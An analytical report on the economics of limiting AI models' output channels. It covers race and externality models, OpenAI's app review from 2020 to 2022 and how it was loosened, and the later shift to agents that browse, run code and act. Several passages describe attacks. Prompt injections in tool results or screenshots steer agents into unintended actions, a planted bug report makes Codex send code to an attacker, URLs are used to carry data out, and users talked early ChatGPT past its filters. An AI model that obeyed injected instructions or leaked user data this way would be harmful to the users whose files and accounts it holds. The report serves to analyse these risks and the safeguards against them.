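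The shop doesn't count losses that fall on other people. If an incident does $50,000 of damage and only $8,000 of it falls on the shop, the shop expects to lose $80 a month and comes out $20 ahead if it is charged nothing extra. Other people together lose an average of $420 a month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes harm to third parties as a typical market failure. A law that made the shop pay for all of the damage would raise its expected loss to $500 a month, and it would go back to drafting refunds, at least if it had $50,000 to lose.

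A firm can use the same reasoning to decide when to keep a human check. If a check costs $10, one output in a hundred contains a serious error, and the reviewer catches 80% of those errors, checking pays only when an uncaught error costs more than $1,250. If the model's error rate drops to one in a thousand, the threshold rises to $12,500. But firms tend to give better models bigger jobs, which raises the cost of an error.

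In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy around this kind of threshold. In their model, a check costs more if the checker's wage is high or the truth takes a long time to come out, and less if the checker is experienced. Firms can afford to check only when that cost is below what the task is worth. They think this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code spread first, since people can check the output in seconds. When faults take years to appear, checking costs too much, so firms have a private reason to deploy the model unchecked, and other people bear part of the risk.

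Some customers, however, are paying partly for a person who will answer for the work, as when a company pays a law firm for a contract. Catalini and colleagues expect this kind of business to grow, because once output is cheap, the scarce services are certifying it and insuring buyers against its faults. They warn against having another model check the output, since the two models may share blind spots.

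It is less certain how long human reviewers will keep improving the results. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first the humans chose most of the moves. Later they mostly picked among the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 human mistakes, even clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents. Any of these could be a reason to keep a reviewer who seldom improves the average result.

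Some people would also be better off if AI could only advise. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model an economy in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass hard problems to people who know more. AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable most, because it solves their hard problems without competing for their work. Its advice is also cheaper because its computers can't be used for production instead. But total output is higher when AI can work on its own, and most of the benefit then goes to the most knowledgeable people. Workers who would prefer the advice-only channel seldom decide what their employer buys.

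### When two sellers compete

A seller also has to consider what its rivals offer. Suppose two companies share a market worth $100 million a year in profit, and each earns $50 million while both sell only narrow channels. If only one widens its channel, it takes 80% of the market. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) splits a fixed market in proportion to each developer's speed, so a developer that skips safety precautions and moves four times as fast as its rival takes the same 80%. Suppose too that each wide product causes incidents with an expected cost of $40 million a year. The companies' earnings then depend on who pays for the incidents.

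| | The company responsible pays | The two companies share the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay narrow | $50m each | $50m each |
| One widens alone | $40m for it, $20m for its rival | $60m for it, $0 for its rival |
| Both widen | $10m each | $10m each |

If each company pays for its own accidents, a company that widens its channels alone earns $40 million instead of $50 million, so both stay narrow. If they share the cost, for instance because one company's accident brings new regulation for both, a company that widens alone earns $60 million. Its rival then does better to widen too, earning $10 million instead of nothing. Both therefore widen, and each earns $10 million instead of $50 million. If outsiders bear the whole cost, both companies widen and still earn $50 million each.

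The example keeps the size of the market fixed. Customers will pay more for wider channels, so the market would probably grow, which makes widening even more attractive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same pressure on real companies, which risk losing market share to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for more testing. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of AI, the labs are building agents because it makes business sense and their users want it. It cites Sam Altman's January 2025 forecast that agents might "join the workforce" that year. Such forecasts show only what sellers expected customers to want, so revenue figures are needed to show what customers paid for.

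*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates how much risk would deter companies from unsafe development in a game where two companies develop AI safely or unsafely, and an unsafe company may lose everything. If each company must commit to one approach, both choose the unsafe one when the chance of ruin is below about 52%. Between 52% and 92%, each company's best choice is to match the other, so both may end up safe or both unsafe. Safety is the sole stable outcome only above 92%. These thresholds are high because a company that is unsafe alone earns about 122 points before allowing for the risk of ruin, compared with 59 for a company in a safe pair.

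### Models of a safety race

In other models, a cautious company risks losing a race to develop a powerful invention. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. With probability s, the winner's AI works, and the winner gets 1 while each other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. Otherwise there is a disaster, and everyone gets 0.

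A team that takes slightly fewer precautions is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at

s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams the risk is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk altogether. Information makes things worse: if the original two teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the risk rises from one half to two thirds.

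A narrow output channel is a precaution in this sense if keeping it slows a company down. But the model has a single winner, whereas a software market usually has room for several sellers, and customers who leave can come back. The model therefore fits a race to a decisive invention better than competition over product features, such as whether a chatbot can issue refunds.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that choose how much computing power to use on making AI more capable. They race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. In the model, competing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would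 take 69 months, with a risk of about 4%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway, and much of the benefit is lost.

Gan took the assumptions of 18 months and 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at that speed. The model is therefore more useful for comparing restraint by one lab with restraint by all than for predicting dates. It also leaves customers out of the labs' payoffs, so it cannot show how much demand for wider channels adds to the pressure.

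Competition does not always produce a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of what is safe, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when that risk is low and hold back when it is high, and at intermediate levels either pattern can be stable. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress, because that firm can build a lead before its rival responds.

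Most incidents with wide channels, such as a wrong refund or a leaked file, are far too small to end a company, so they probably belong in the low-risk case. But the market does favor restraint in one respect, because rivals can see a new product's permissions on the day it goes on sale.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that companies will race no matter how large the shared catastrophe is. This makes sense if each company expects its rival to go ahead regardless, because it would then suffer the catastrophe whether or not it held back, and the size of the loss would hardly affect its decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival also wants to avoid disaster and may stop, which can make restraint worthwhile. A company considering a limit on its own products therefore needs to know whether its competitors would do the same.

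For ordinary accidents, competition can make companies more careful. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers a provider that supplies a model to competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of accidents, and an agency with higher costs loses business to its competitors. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it does not receive the full benefit. But Tsoy assumes that safety investment never makes the model less useful, whereas narrowing a channel usually makes it less useful. An agency whose chatbot can only suggest flights will lose bookings to one whose chatbot can reserve them, so it will keep the narrower channel only if it expects accidents to cost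 more than those bookings are worth.

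## Limits on text output and how they were lifted, 2020 to 2022

When OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, the API's model, GPT-3, could only return text, and OpenAI restricted what customers could build with it. By December 2022, OpenAI had dropped most of those restrictions and was running its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT. The output was still text for a person to read, but users could ask for far more of it, on almost any subject, and developers no longer needed OpenAI's approval to launch a product.

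### The review before launch

OpenAI reviewed each application before launch, considering whether the company already supported that kind of use, how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. Limits on length or topic counted in the application's favor, as did human review.

*Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021), an unofficial handbook, warned developers that the only way to find out whether OpenAI would allow an application was to submit it. Its example application answered questions from a file of answers supplied by the developer. According to the handbook, OpenAI's guidelines suggested that an application this limited was "almost-always approvable". The example was fairly close to a low-bandwidth oracle, since the developer had settled the answers in advance.

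Developers applied on a pre-launch form, which OpenAI later replaced with a simpler one. They stated the maximum amount of text a user could enter and the maximum number of tokens the model could return, and included a few sample prompts, especially if they wanted more than the default number of tokens. They also sent a video of each feature, no more than two minutes long, showing someone type at least one irrelevant or inappropriate request. Finally, they described their own safeguards, such as content filters, humans in the loop and notices that a machine had written the text. OpenAI usually replied within two business days.

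By March 2021 more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and OpenAI was generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). OpenAI still reviewed every application and required safeguards such as limits on how fast users could send requests, identity checks, or human review. It had built a filter that sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe, and had set it to err on the side of caution, which increased the amount of harmless text it flagged.

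### What a length limit cost

Some of the limits were very tight. In *Confused with the use case guideline*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer quoted a rule under which OpenAI "sometimes" approved summarizers that accepted at most 150 tokens of input, or about 110 words, and used the content filter to block unsafe text. Text that short rarely needs summarizing, so the limit was probably meant to make it harder for users to type instructions instead of an article and use the summarizer as a general text generator.

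The developer asked whether the limit applied to the user's whole text or to each request, and understood from a reply that an application might split a 600-token text into four requests and still be approved. If so, the limit had the same weakness as a cap on the number of bits an oracle can send, because several permitted messages can add up to one that nobody would have permitted.

Length limits also reduced what OpenAI could charge, because it billed by the token for both the prompt and the reply. The pre-launch form listed prices of about $60 per million tokens for davinci, the most capable version of GPT-3, and $6 for curie, a smaller version. At the davinci price, summarizing a 150-token text in 50 tokens brought in 1.2 cents.

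A chatbot earned OpenAI much more than a summarizer. GPT-3 had no memory between requests, so, as *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) explains, a chat application had to send the earlier messages again each time. Suppose a user writes 50 tokens per message and the model replies with 100. By the tenth message, the input is 1,400 tokens, over nine times the summarizer's limit. The ten exchanges together use 7,250 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which would cost the developer about 50 cents, or 41 times as much as the summary. OpenAI therefore had a direct financial reason to allow long, open-ended conversations.

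### Project December

OpenAI's best-known refusal concerned Project December, a chatbot service that Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, built in the summer of 2020 with a GPT-3 login lent to him by one of his Twitter followers. According to *The Jessica Simulation* (Fagone, 2021), a San Francisco Chronicle feature, users paid $5 for 1,000 credits to spend on conversations with built-in characters, such as a friendly companion called Samantha, or with characters they created from a short description and a sample line of speech. Joshua Barbeau, a freelance writer, used old messages from his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier, to create an imitation of her, and his first conversation with it lasted ten hours.

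Rohrer said on CodeNewbie, a podcast for programmers, that the project had been possible only because OpenAI hadn't noticed it. After the Chronicle article in July 2021, he asked OpenAI for more capacity. According to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), OpenAI replied that it was concerned people could train the bots to be racist or overtly sexual, and told him to water the project down or close it.

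The public record of OpenAI's conditions comes mostly from Rohrer, because OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment from The Register, the news site that first reported the dispute. He said OpenAI wanted him to monitor and record all conversations and flag some of them. The terms also included an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused, calling this a gross violation of users' privacy. He said OpenAI feared a bot might encourage a depressed user to commit suicide or tell someone how to vote. On September 1, 2021, he posted the email that ended his access, and ten days later he complained that OpenAI was searching prompts for "Samantha" and closing any matching accounts, as Gadgets 360 (2021) reported.

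OpenAI allowed some artificial companions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* lists Replika, a companion chatbot, among the services that tried the API before its launch. OpenAI's March 2021 post also promoted Lucy, a Fable Studio character who held natural conversations with people. But the makers of both had gained access through OpenAI's own program, and Rohrer had not. His users could also invent any character they liked, and he would not monitor what they did with it.

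By the measures used so far, Project December had a narrow channel. Its replies were usually a few sentences long, only the user saw them, and they triggered no other actions by themselves. OpenAI worried about how they might affect the user. *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, another thread on its forum, lists the risks behind its chatbot rules, including distress, incitement to violence, persuading users to believe harmful things about groups of people, and physical damage if someone connected the API to machinery. Rohrer thought it laughable that such a chatbot could be dangerous. A columnist in TNW's *I can’t believe I have to say this* (2021) objected to at least one use of it, calling it dangerous to pretend that GPT-3 could speak for the dead.

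When OpenAI cut Rohrer off, he had already connected Project December to GPT-J, EleutherAI's open-source competitor to GPT-3. According to Futurism, Samantha ran on weaker models for a while before he shut it down. OpenAI could keep such a service from using GPT-3, but it could not stop someone from offering a worse version.

### From checking products to watching users

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) includes a changelog that goes back to February 2021. The table lists the changelog's main entries for the period and adds two events the changelog omits, the end of the waiting list and the launch of ChatGPT.

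| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| February 26, 2021 | Clarified that developers could not build tweet or Instagram generators |
| March 12, 2021 | Added detailed requirements for individual cases |
| November 15, 2021 | Added guidelines on content and revised its lists of allowed and disallowed uses |
| November 18, 2021 | Dropped the waiting list for the API |
| January 19, 2022 | Simplified the rules for copywriting and for writing and editing articles |
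| March 9, 2022 | Reorganized the rules as "App Review" |
| June 7, 2022 | Grouped the requirements by category of application |
| October 25, 2022 | Let developers who followed the rules launch without waiting for approval |
| November 9, 2022 | Stopped requiring developers to register applications |
| November 30, 2022 | Launched ChatGPT |

The rules did not loosen steadily. In the first entries they became tighter or more detailed, and the January 2022 entry records only simpler rules, which may not have been more permissive. When OpenAI dropped the waiting list, developers could start experimenting at once, but the company still reviewed their applications before launch (OpenAI, 2021). In the same announcement, it prohibited nine categories of content, including political campaigning, spam, malware and sexual material.

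The larger change came in the autumn of 2022. Until then, developers had to wait for OpenAI's decision on their product, so OpenAI could, at least in principle, stop a bad product before anyone used it. From October, compliant developers could launch as soon as they submitted an application, and from November they no longer had to submit one. OpenAI now relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations, which was much quicker for honest developers but meant that OpenAI could catch a bad product only after people had begun to use it.

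### AI21's limit on audiences

AI21, an Israeli company that sells its own language models, took a different approach. Its *Usage Guidelines* let developers launch without approval, but forbid them from having a program automatically post the model's text on any public site where more than 100 people might see it. A bot may post in a seven-person team chat, but a Twitter bot needs a person to check each tweet first. A customer service bot may talk to any number of customers, as long as it talks to each one separately. The rule was still on AI21's documentation site in August 2026.

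AI21 restricts how many people a single unchecked output can reach, but not how long it can be. This limits an output's effects more directly than counting tokens does, because a short false tweet can reach a million people, while a long false reply to one customer reaches only that customer. The rule does less to prevent repeated errors, since a service bot can give the same bad advice in 10,000 private conversations without breaking it.

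AI21's rule is also more flexible than OpenAI's rule on tweets, at least as the changelog describes it, because AI21's customers can sell a tweet generator if a person approves the results. But fifteen seconds of checking at $20 an hour costs about 8 cents, while the 50 tokens of a tweet cost 0.3 cents at OpenAI's davinci price. A marketing agency might accept the added expense for a client's account. A spammer trying to flood Twitter would not, and the rule is presumably meant to deter spammers.

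AI21 also requires developers to write at least 60 characters of every prompt, about ten words, so that an application has some function of its own and doesn't simply pass on whatever its users type. An application with more than 100 users a month must also give them a way to report harmful text.

### ChatGPT as a change of channel

ChatGPT appeared three weeks after OpenAI stopped registering applications. Until then, most people who used a GPT-3 model did so through another company's product, built for a particular purpose. ChatGPT gave the public direct access to OpenAI's model and let them decide what to use it for. It could cover more subjects, write at greater length and reach more users than those earlier products, but it could not browse the web or use other software until 2023.

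A reviewer using the 2020 criteria would have had trouble approving anything as open-ended as ChatGPT, especially as no person checked its replies before users read them. It is only partly fair to say that OpenAI had punished Rohrer for something it did itself less than 15 months later, because the condition Rohrer rejected was monitoring. By late 2022, OpenAI was checking both prompts and replies in real time, as *Structured Like a Language Model* describes. A separate model scored text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and OpenAI issued alerts when a prompt or reply broke its rules.

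OpenAI also expected ChatGPT to avoid some subjects. Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, describes how it was supposed to stick to a script on hate, violence and sex. Earlier topic limits had kept each application to its own subject, but ChatGPT could discuss anything except a list of forbidden subjects, which made it a much wider channel and harder to police.

The filters had mixed results at first. A week after the launch, *The Playground is Open* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, called them "very basic" and cited computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's observation that users could get around them through conversation. When asked how to 3D print a pistol, the model warned that this was dangerous and illegal in many countries, then outlined the steps.

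### Why OpenAI lifted the limits

OpenAI said it loosened its limits because its safeguards had improved. It announced the end of the waiting list with the line "Wider availability made possible by safety progress", and in March 2022 it wrote that it had become more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. It did not publish error rates for its filters, so outsiders could not judge how much they had improved. But its behavior fits the explanation. In November 2021 it banned adult content because, it said, its system could not reliably tell harmful material from acceptable material. It said it intended to allow acceptable uses in some categories as the system improved. OpenAI would have had less reason to admit this weakness if it had only wanted an excuse to sell more.

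The lifting of length limits has a more specific explanation. After a pilot study of longer output, OpenAI reported that its caps had "little effect on policy violations". It had also come to think that short posts that spread misleading content or drew attention to it might be more dangerous than the long articles it had first worried about. Its early rule against tweet generators therefore seems better judged than its length limits. The finding is useful, but the evidence for it is limited because OpenAI gave no figures and piloted long-form writing with a small number of customers, who were probably better behaved than the general public.

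The same document gives less support to the idea that OpenAI had found little harm. OpenAI had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" who tried to misuse GPT-3, some of them in ways it had not expected, such as promoting dubious medical products or acting out racist fantasies. The platform had tens of thousands of developers, so hundreds of offenders might be a few percent of users or much less, but the count leaves out anyone OpenAI missed. OpenAI also acknowledged that its models' social impact was very hard to measure. It learned that misuse took different forms from those its limits were designed to prevent, which is a reason to change the limits but not evidence that the product was harmless.

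Reviewing applications also cost money, though OpenAI never gave this as a reason. A rough calculation suggests that the cost mattered only for small customers. The 4.5 billion words a day that OpenAI reported in March 2021 come to about 6 billion tokens. If curie had written all of them, they would have brought in $36,000 a day at the form's prices, or about $120 for each of 300 applications. At that average, less than a week of revenue would have covered a full-day review costing $500. But a student project that used 100,000 tokens a month would have brought in 60 cents, too little to ever cover even a quick review. Once anyone could sign up, OpenAI could expect many more such customers. It later wrote that it wanted to minimize "excessive friction" for developers, and it dropped the wait for approval 11 months after opening sign-ups.

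Demand is the hardest explanation to test. OpenAI earned more from longer outputs and from more applications. It also faced competition, since AI21 let developers launch without approval and GPT-J gave Rohrer an alternative. But OpenAI's announcements mention neither AI21 nor GPT-J, and ChatGPT became popular too late to have caused the changes. OpenAI probably kept looking for cheaper substitutes for its limits because of demand, and it thought it had found one because it was confident in monitoring.

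OpenAI could make that substitution because it had adopted the limits to prevent misuse by customers, whom it could monitor and cut off. It kept human review where a mistake would harm someone other than the user. Its October 2025 rules still forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as credit, insurance, employment, housing and medicine. A landlord can therefore request a 5,000-word report on a prospective tenant without OpenAI's prior approval, but a person has to review the decision to reject the tenant, even though that decision is only one bit of output.

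## From read-only browsing to agents that act, 2023 to 2026

For nearly four months after its launch, ChatGPT could only write text. On March 23, 2023, OpenAI began giving a small group of users access to plugins, which connected ChatGPT to other software so it could look things up, run calculations and use outside services. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the browser could fetch web pages but not submit forms, code ran without internet access, and plugins could act only at a user's explicit request. By late 2026, OpenAI had loosened all three restrictions in at least some of its products.

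### What each limit blocked

A web browser sends a GET request to ask a server for a page and a POST request to submit data, such as an order, a comment or a password. OpenAI's browser sent only GET requests, so ChatGPT could read an airline's timetable but not normally buy a ticket. An OpenAI co-founder had said that the company would be much more cautious about POST requests, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1*.

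OpenAI acknowledged that the GET limit reduced some risks without eliminating them. One reason is that a web address can carry data. If each character can be any of 64, it holds 6 bits, so a 2,000-character address can carry 12,000 bits to whoever owns the site, compared with at most 8,800 bits in a 500-token reply. Some sites also act on a GET request. For example, opening a link can be enough to unsubscribe from a mailing list.

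The code interpreter ran Python programs in a sandbox behind a firewall. Users could upload files and download the results. Without internet access, a program could not send those files to a stranger or attack another computer, but it also could not fetch today's exchange rates or install a missing package. OpenAI accepted this loss as "the right initial tradeoff", and the word "initial" suggests the company expected to revise the limit.

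The rule about explicit requests was harder to enforce because it relied on the model to judge what the user had asked for. Users chose which plugins to turn on at the start of a conversation, and the model then decided when to call them. A firewall blocks a connection whatever the model writes, but a prompt injection could mislead the model's judgment. OpenAI's testers found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions or misuse the information they received.

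### Zapier, Anthropic and the publishers

One of the first plugins came from Zapier, a company that links office programs so that an event in one can trigger an action in another. The day after the launch, the AI safety researcher davidad (2023) pointed out on Twitter that OpenAI had cut its code sandbox off from the internet for safety while giving ChatGPT access to more than 50,000 actions in 5,000 apps. Choosing one of 50,000 actions takes less than 16 bits of output. ChatGPT could send an email through Zapier in the same conversation where it ran sandboxed code that could not send one.

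OpenAI described third-party plugins as a "safety-first method of connecting our models to the outside world", and it had a reason to treat them differently from programs. A plugin offers named operations, and its maker can leave out the dangerous ones, while a program can attempt anything the network allows. That argument is much stronger for a restaurant-booking plugin with a handful of operations than for Zapier. Nobody could check every combination of Zapier's 50,000 actions, and one reply to davidad suggested that some of them must come close to running code. The firewall guarded against bad programs but did little to limit what ChatGPT as a whole could affect.

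OpenAI's announcement also gave commercial reasons for plugins. Users had wanted them since ChatGPT's launch, and Sam Altman called them "a heavily requested feature", as The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins are publishers' worst nightmare* reported. OpenAI cited its own working paper on jobs, which found that models with tools would probably have much greater economic effects than models alone. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary, adding tools raised the share of jobs potentially exposed to language models from 14% to 46%. This estimate describes what the technology could do and doesn't measure what customers would pay for.

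About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic gave its model access to Zapier. The Center for AI Safety thought OpenAI's decision had likely put pressure on Anthropic. The timing fits, but a week is little time to build and test such a connection, so Anthropic may have started before it knew about plugins. Zapier presumably wanted its service to work with every popular model, and after connecting one, it could connect another with less effort. We can infer that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic thought access to thousands of apps was too dangerous to offer in 2023. To conclude that competition changed Anthropic's decision, we would need evidence that Anthropic had planned to wait.

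The first new channel OpenAI had to close was its read-only browser, Browse with Bing, which it had opened to paying subscribers in May 2023. In late June, users noticed that it could show them paywalled articles. OpenAI disabled it on July 3 "in order to do right by content owners", according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Browse with Bing temporarily disabled* (2023).

Browsing returned for paying customers about twelve weeks later, at the end of September. OpenAI announced this on social media without a blog post (Lazzaro, 2023, *ChatGPT plugs into the internet's real-time data firehose*). The GET-only rule had worked as intended throughout, preventing ChatGPT from changing anything on other people's sites. The publishers objected to something the rule did not cover, which was that ChatGPT could read their content and repeat it to someone who had not paid for it. OpenAI had disabled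 browsing within days of the discovery, even though this took the feature away from subscribers who liked it. This suggests that a company will close a popular channel quickly when an identifiable group of outsiders is losing money.

### From function calls to whole computers

On June 13, 2023, OpenAI let developers connect its models to their own software, using a method explained in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). A developer describes a function, such as one that sends an email, and the model replies with the function's name and the details to use, including the address and text. The developer's program then runs the function. OpenAI said this connected its models to outside tools more reliably than before.

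OpenAI had chosen the first plugin makers and admitted users from a waiting list, but for function calling it mostly gave advice. It said developers could protect their products by using only trusted tools and by asking the user to confirm before the program sent an email, posted online or made a purchase. OpenAI acknowledged that someone had already demonstrated an attack in which text returned by a tool led the model to take unintended actions. But leaving out the confirmation step would make a product smoother to use, and the API would work just as well without it. Holden Karnofsky had distinguished an agent from a tool by its instruction to execute actions, which developers could now add in a few lines of code.

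Someone still had to write a function for each program the model used. Anthropic removed that requirement on October 22, 2024, with a public beta described in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). Claude received screenshots of a computer and replied with mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. A plugin's maker decides which operations to offer, but a model that uses the screen can press any button a person can, without the cooperation of the company that made the software.

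The programmer Simon Willison (2024) pointed out in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* that the customer supplied the computer. The customer therefore also decided how well to isolate it. OpenAI, by contrast, ran its code sandbox on its own machines. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Unveils AI Assistant That Can Navigate Computer Screens*, Anthropic restricted posting on social media, creating accounts and using government websites, and developers could add human oversight. Anthropic also warned that screenshots might contain prompt injections and encouraged customers to start with low-risk tasks (The Stack, 2024).

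Anthropic's stated reason was that using software as people do would "unlock a huge range of applications", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Can Control Your Computer*. The model could take hundreds of steps in a row, but it was slow and made many mistakes. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, it scored 14.9%, against 7.7% for the next-best model and 70–75% for people. At that level, few customers would have let it do important work unsupervised, even if the rules allowed it.

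A month later Anthropic made the older method easier too, by releasing the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets one connector for a program work with many models. Anthropic said it did this because developers had been writing a separate integration for every data source. OpenAI had predicted standards of this kind in its plugin announcement. The protocol's rules call for the user's consent before a model uses a tool, but each application has to implement that itself. *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026) reports that by August 2026 ChatGPT's directory held more than 1,000 plugins, and that most of the apps in them used the protocol.

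### The end of read-only browsing

On January 23, 2025, OpenAI released a browser that could submit forms, 22 months after it had announced one that could only read pages. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an agent that typed, clicked and scrolled in its own browser and could order groceries or book a campsite. Like Anthropic's computer use, it worked from screenshots and needed no special connection to each site (OpenAI, *Computer-Using Agent*, 2025). OpenAI said that letting AI use the same interfaces as people made it more useful and saved people time on everyday tasks.

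Several safeguards took the place of the GET rule:

- Operator handed control to the user for passwords and payment details, and OpenAI did not record what the user typed.
- It was supposed to ask for approval before any significant step, such as submitting an order or sending an email.
- OpenAI trained it to decline some tasks altogether, including bank transactions and decisions on job applications.
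- On sensitive sites such as email, the user had to watch it work.
- A second model looked for suspicious behavior and could pause the task.

These safeguards covered more dangers than the old rule but were less certain to work. The 2023 browser could not send a POST request, even if a web page had completely fooled the model. Operator could submit any form, which gave users an agent that could finish a purchase, but it asked first because OpenAI had trained it to. OpenAI said that Operator "should ask for approval".

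Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) described AI companies as racing to move their models beyond the chat box, although OpenAI's demonstrations showed only slightly easier ways to buy concert tickets and groceries. Operator came three months after Anthropic's computer use, whereas OpenAI had moved first in the Zapier episode. This pattern could be the result of rivalry, or of both companies' models learning to read screens at about the same time.

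On July 17, 2025, OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent. According to a review in the newsletter Every, each request got a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data center, with a browser and a command line. OpenAI's reason for the merger was that Operator could use websites but was poor at long analysis, while its research tool had the opposite weakness. The agent still asked the user before taking consequential actions.

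ChatGPT Work, an agent that OpenAI launched in July 2026, still asks for the user's approval before it submits certain forms, makes a purchase or changes a setting, according to Learn Prompting's *ChatGPT Can Book and Browse While Signed In As You*. The user signs in by hand, and the model never sees the password, but the browser stays signed in for later tasks. By default, ChatGPT Work also asks before it uses a website, although users can change this, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*.

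### Opening the code sandbox

The ban on internet access for code lasted longer. When OpenAI released Codex, an agent that writes and tests software, it ran each copy in a cloud container with no internet access, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), dated May 16. OpenAI let users turn on internet access 18 days later, on June 3. Altman wrote that there were "complex tradeoffs" and that people should read about the risks, as reported in *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025).

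OpenAI's *Agent internet access* illustrates the main risk with an example of a malicious bug report. An attacker only has to file a report that contains a one-line command and a request for its output. If a user asks Codex to fix the bug and Codex runs the command, the user's most recent code change is sent to the attacker's server.

Internet access in Codex is therefore off by default, and users who turn it on can limit it to approved sites. OpenAI supplied a list of 71 sites that host common software packages, but Willison warned that any of these sites might offer a way to leak data. Users can also block all requests except GET and two similar types. OpenAI had imposed this rule on all users of its browsing tool in 2023, but made it optional in Codex two years later.

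Codex also separates work that needs a network connection from work that doesn't. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a setup phase that can use the network to install packages and can read passwords or keys the user supplied. The container deletes those secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default. An attacker who takes control of the agent therefore finds none of those secrets to steal and, unless the user has turned on network access, cannot send anything out.

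GitHub (2025) gave customers similar choices on July 15, six weeks after OpenAI. Its Copilot coding agent had started with a firewall and a recommended list of sites "to help protect your data". Customers could now add sites, replace GitHub's list with a stricter one, or turn the firewall off. If the firewall blocked a request, the agent added a warning to the code it submitted for review. Both companies kept cautious defaults that customers could change.

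By January 2026, ChatGPT's original sandbox could install packages through an internal OpenAI server and download files from the web, but its programs still could not contact other computers directly. *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (Willison, 2026) describes an attempt to make ChatGPT leak data by downloading from a web address with the data added at the end. ChatGPT refused because it could download only from addresses it had already viewed in the conversation.

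This restriction sharply reduces how much a download can disclose. An address the model writes freely can carry 12,000 bits, but choosing one of 32 addresses already on the page carries only 5. The low-bandwidth oracle depends on the same principle. The protection wasn't perfect. Willison got a short invented address past a related browsing tool before a filter stopped a longer one, and a series of downloads can disclose more than a single one.

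ChatGPT Work has full internet access. When Willison tested it in August 2026, it could copy code from GitHub, install packages and contact outside services, according to news.baeke.info (2026). The ordinary Chat mode still blocked outbound connections and had apparently lost the ability to install packages. OpenAI had kept its "initial" tradeoff for more than three years in the product that introduced it, while also selling a version without it.

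### Working while the user is away

The 2023 rule that actions needed a user's explicit request still holds literally, because someone has to start each agent, but one request can now cover more. In January 2025 OpenAI introduced Scheduled Tasks, which let users ask ChatGPT to do something at a future time or every day. These tasks were mostly reminders and briefings, since ChatGPT had few ways to act on its own.

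On April 22, 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced agents that a team could share and that would "keep working even when you’re not". They could write reports and code and respond to messages. OpenAI said a team could build an agent once and improve it over time. The organization set the agents' permissions in advance, so general decisions by an administrator partly replaced users' decisions about specific actions.

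ChatGPT Work followed on July 9. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes an agent that can work on a project for hours, use connected apps such as Slack and Gmail, and operate the user's own computer in the background. The agent can start tasks on a schedule or in response to an event, such as updating a presentation whenever feedback arrives by email. Letting incoming email trigger tasks is convenient for the user, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to send the agent a prompt injection.

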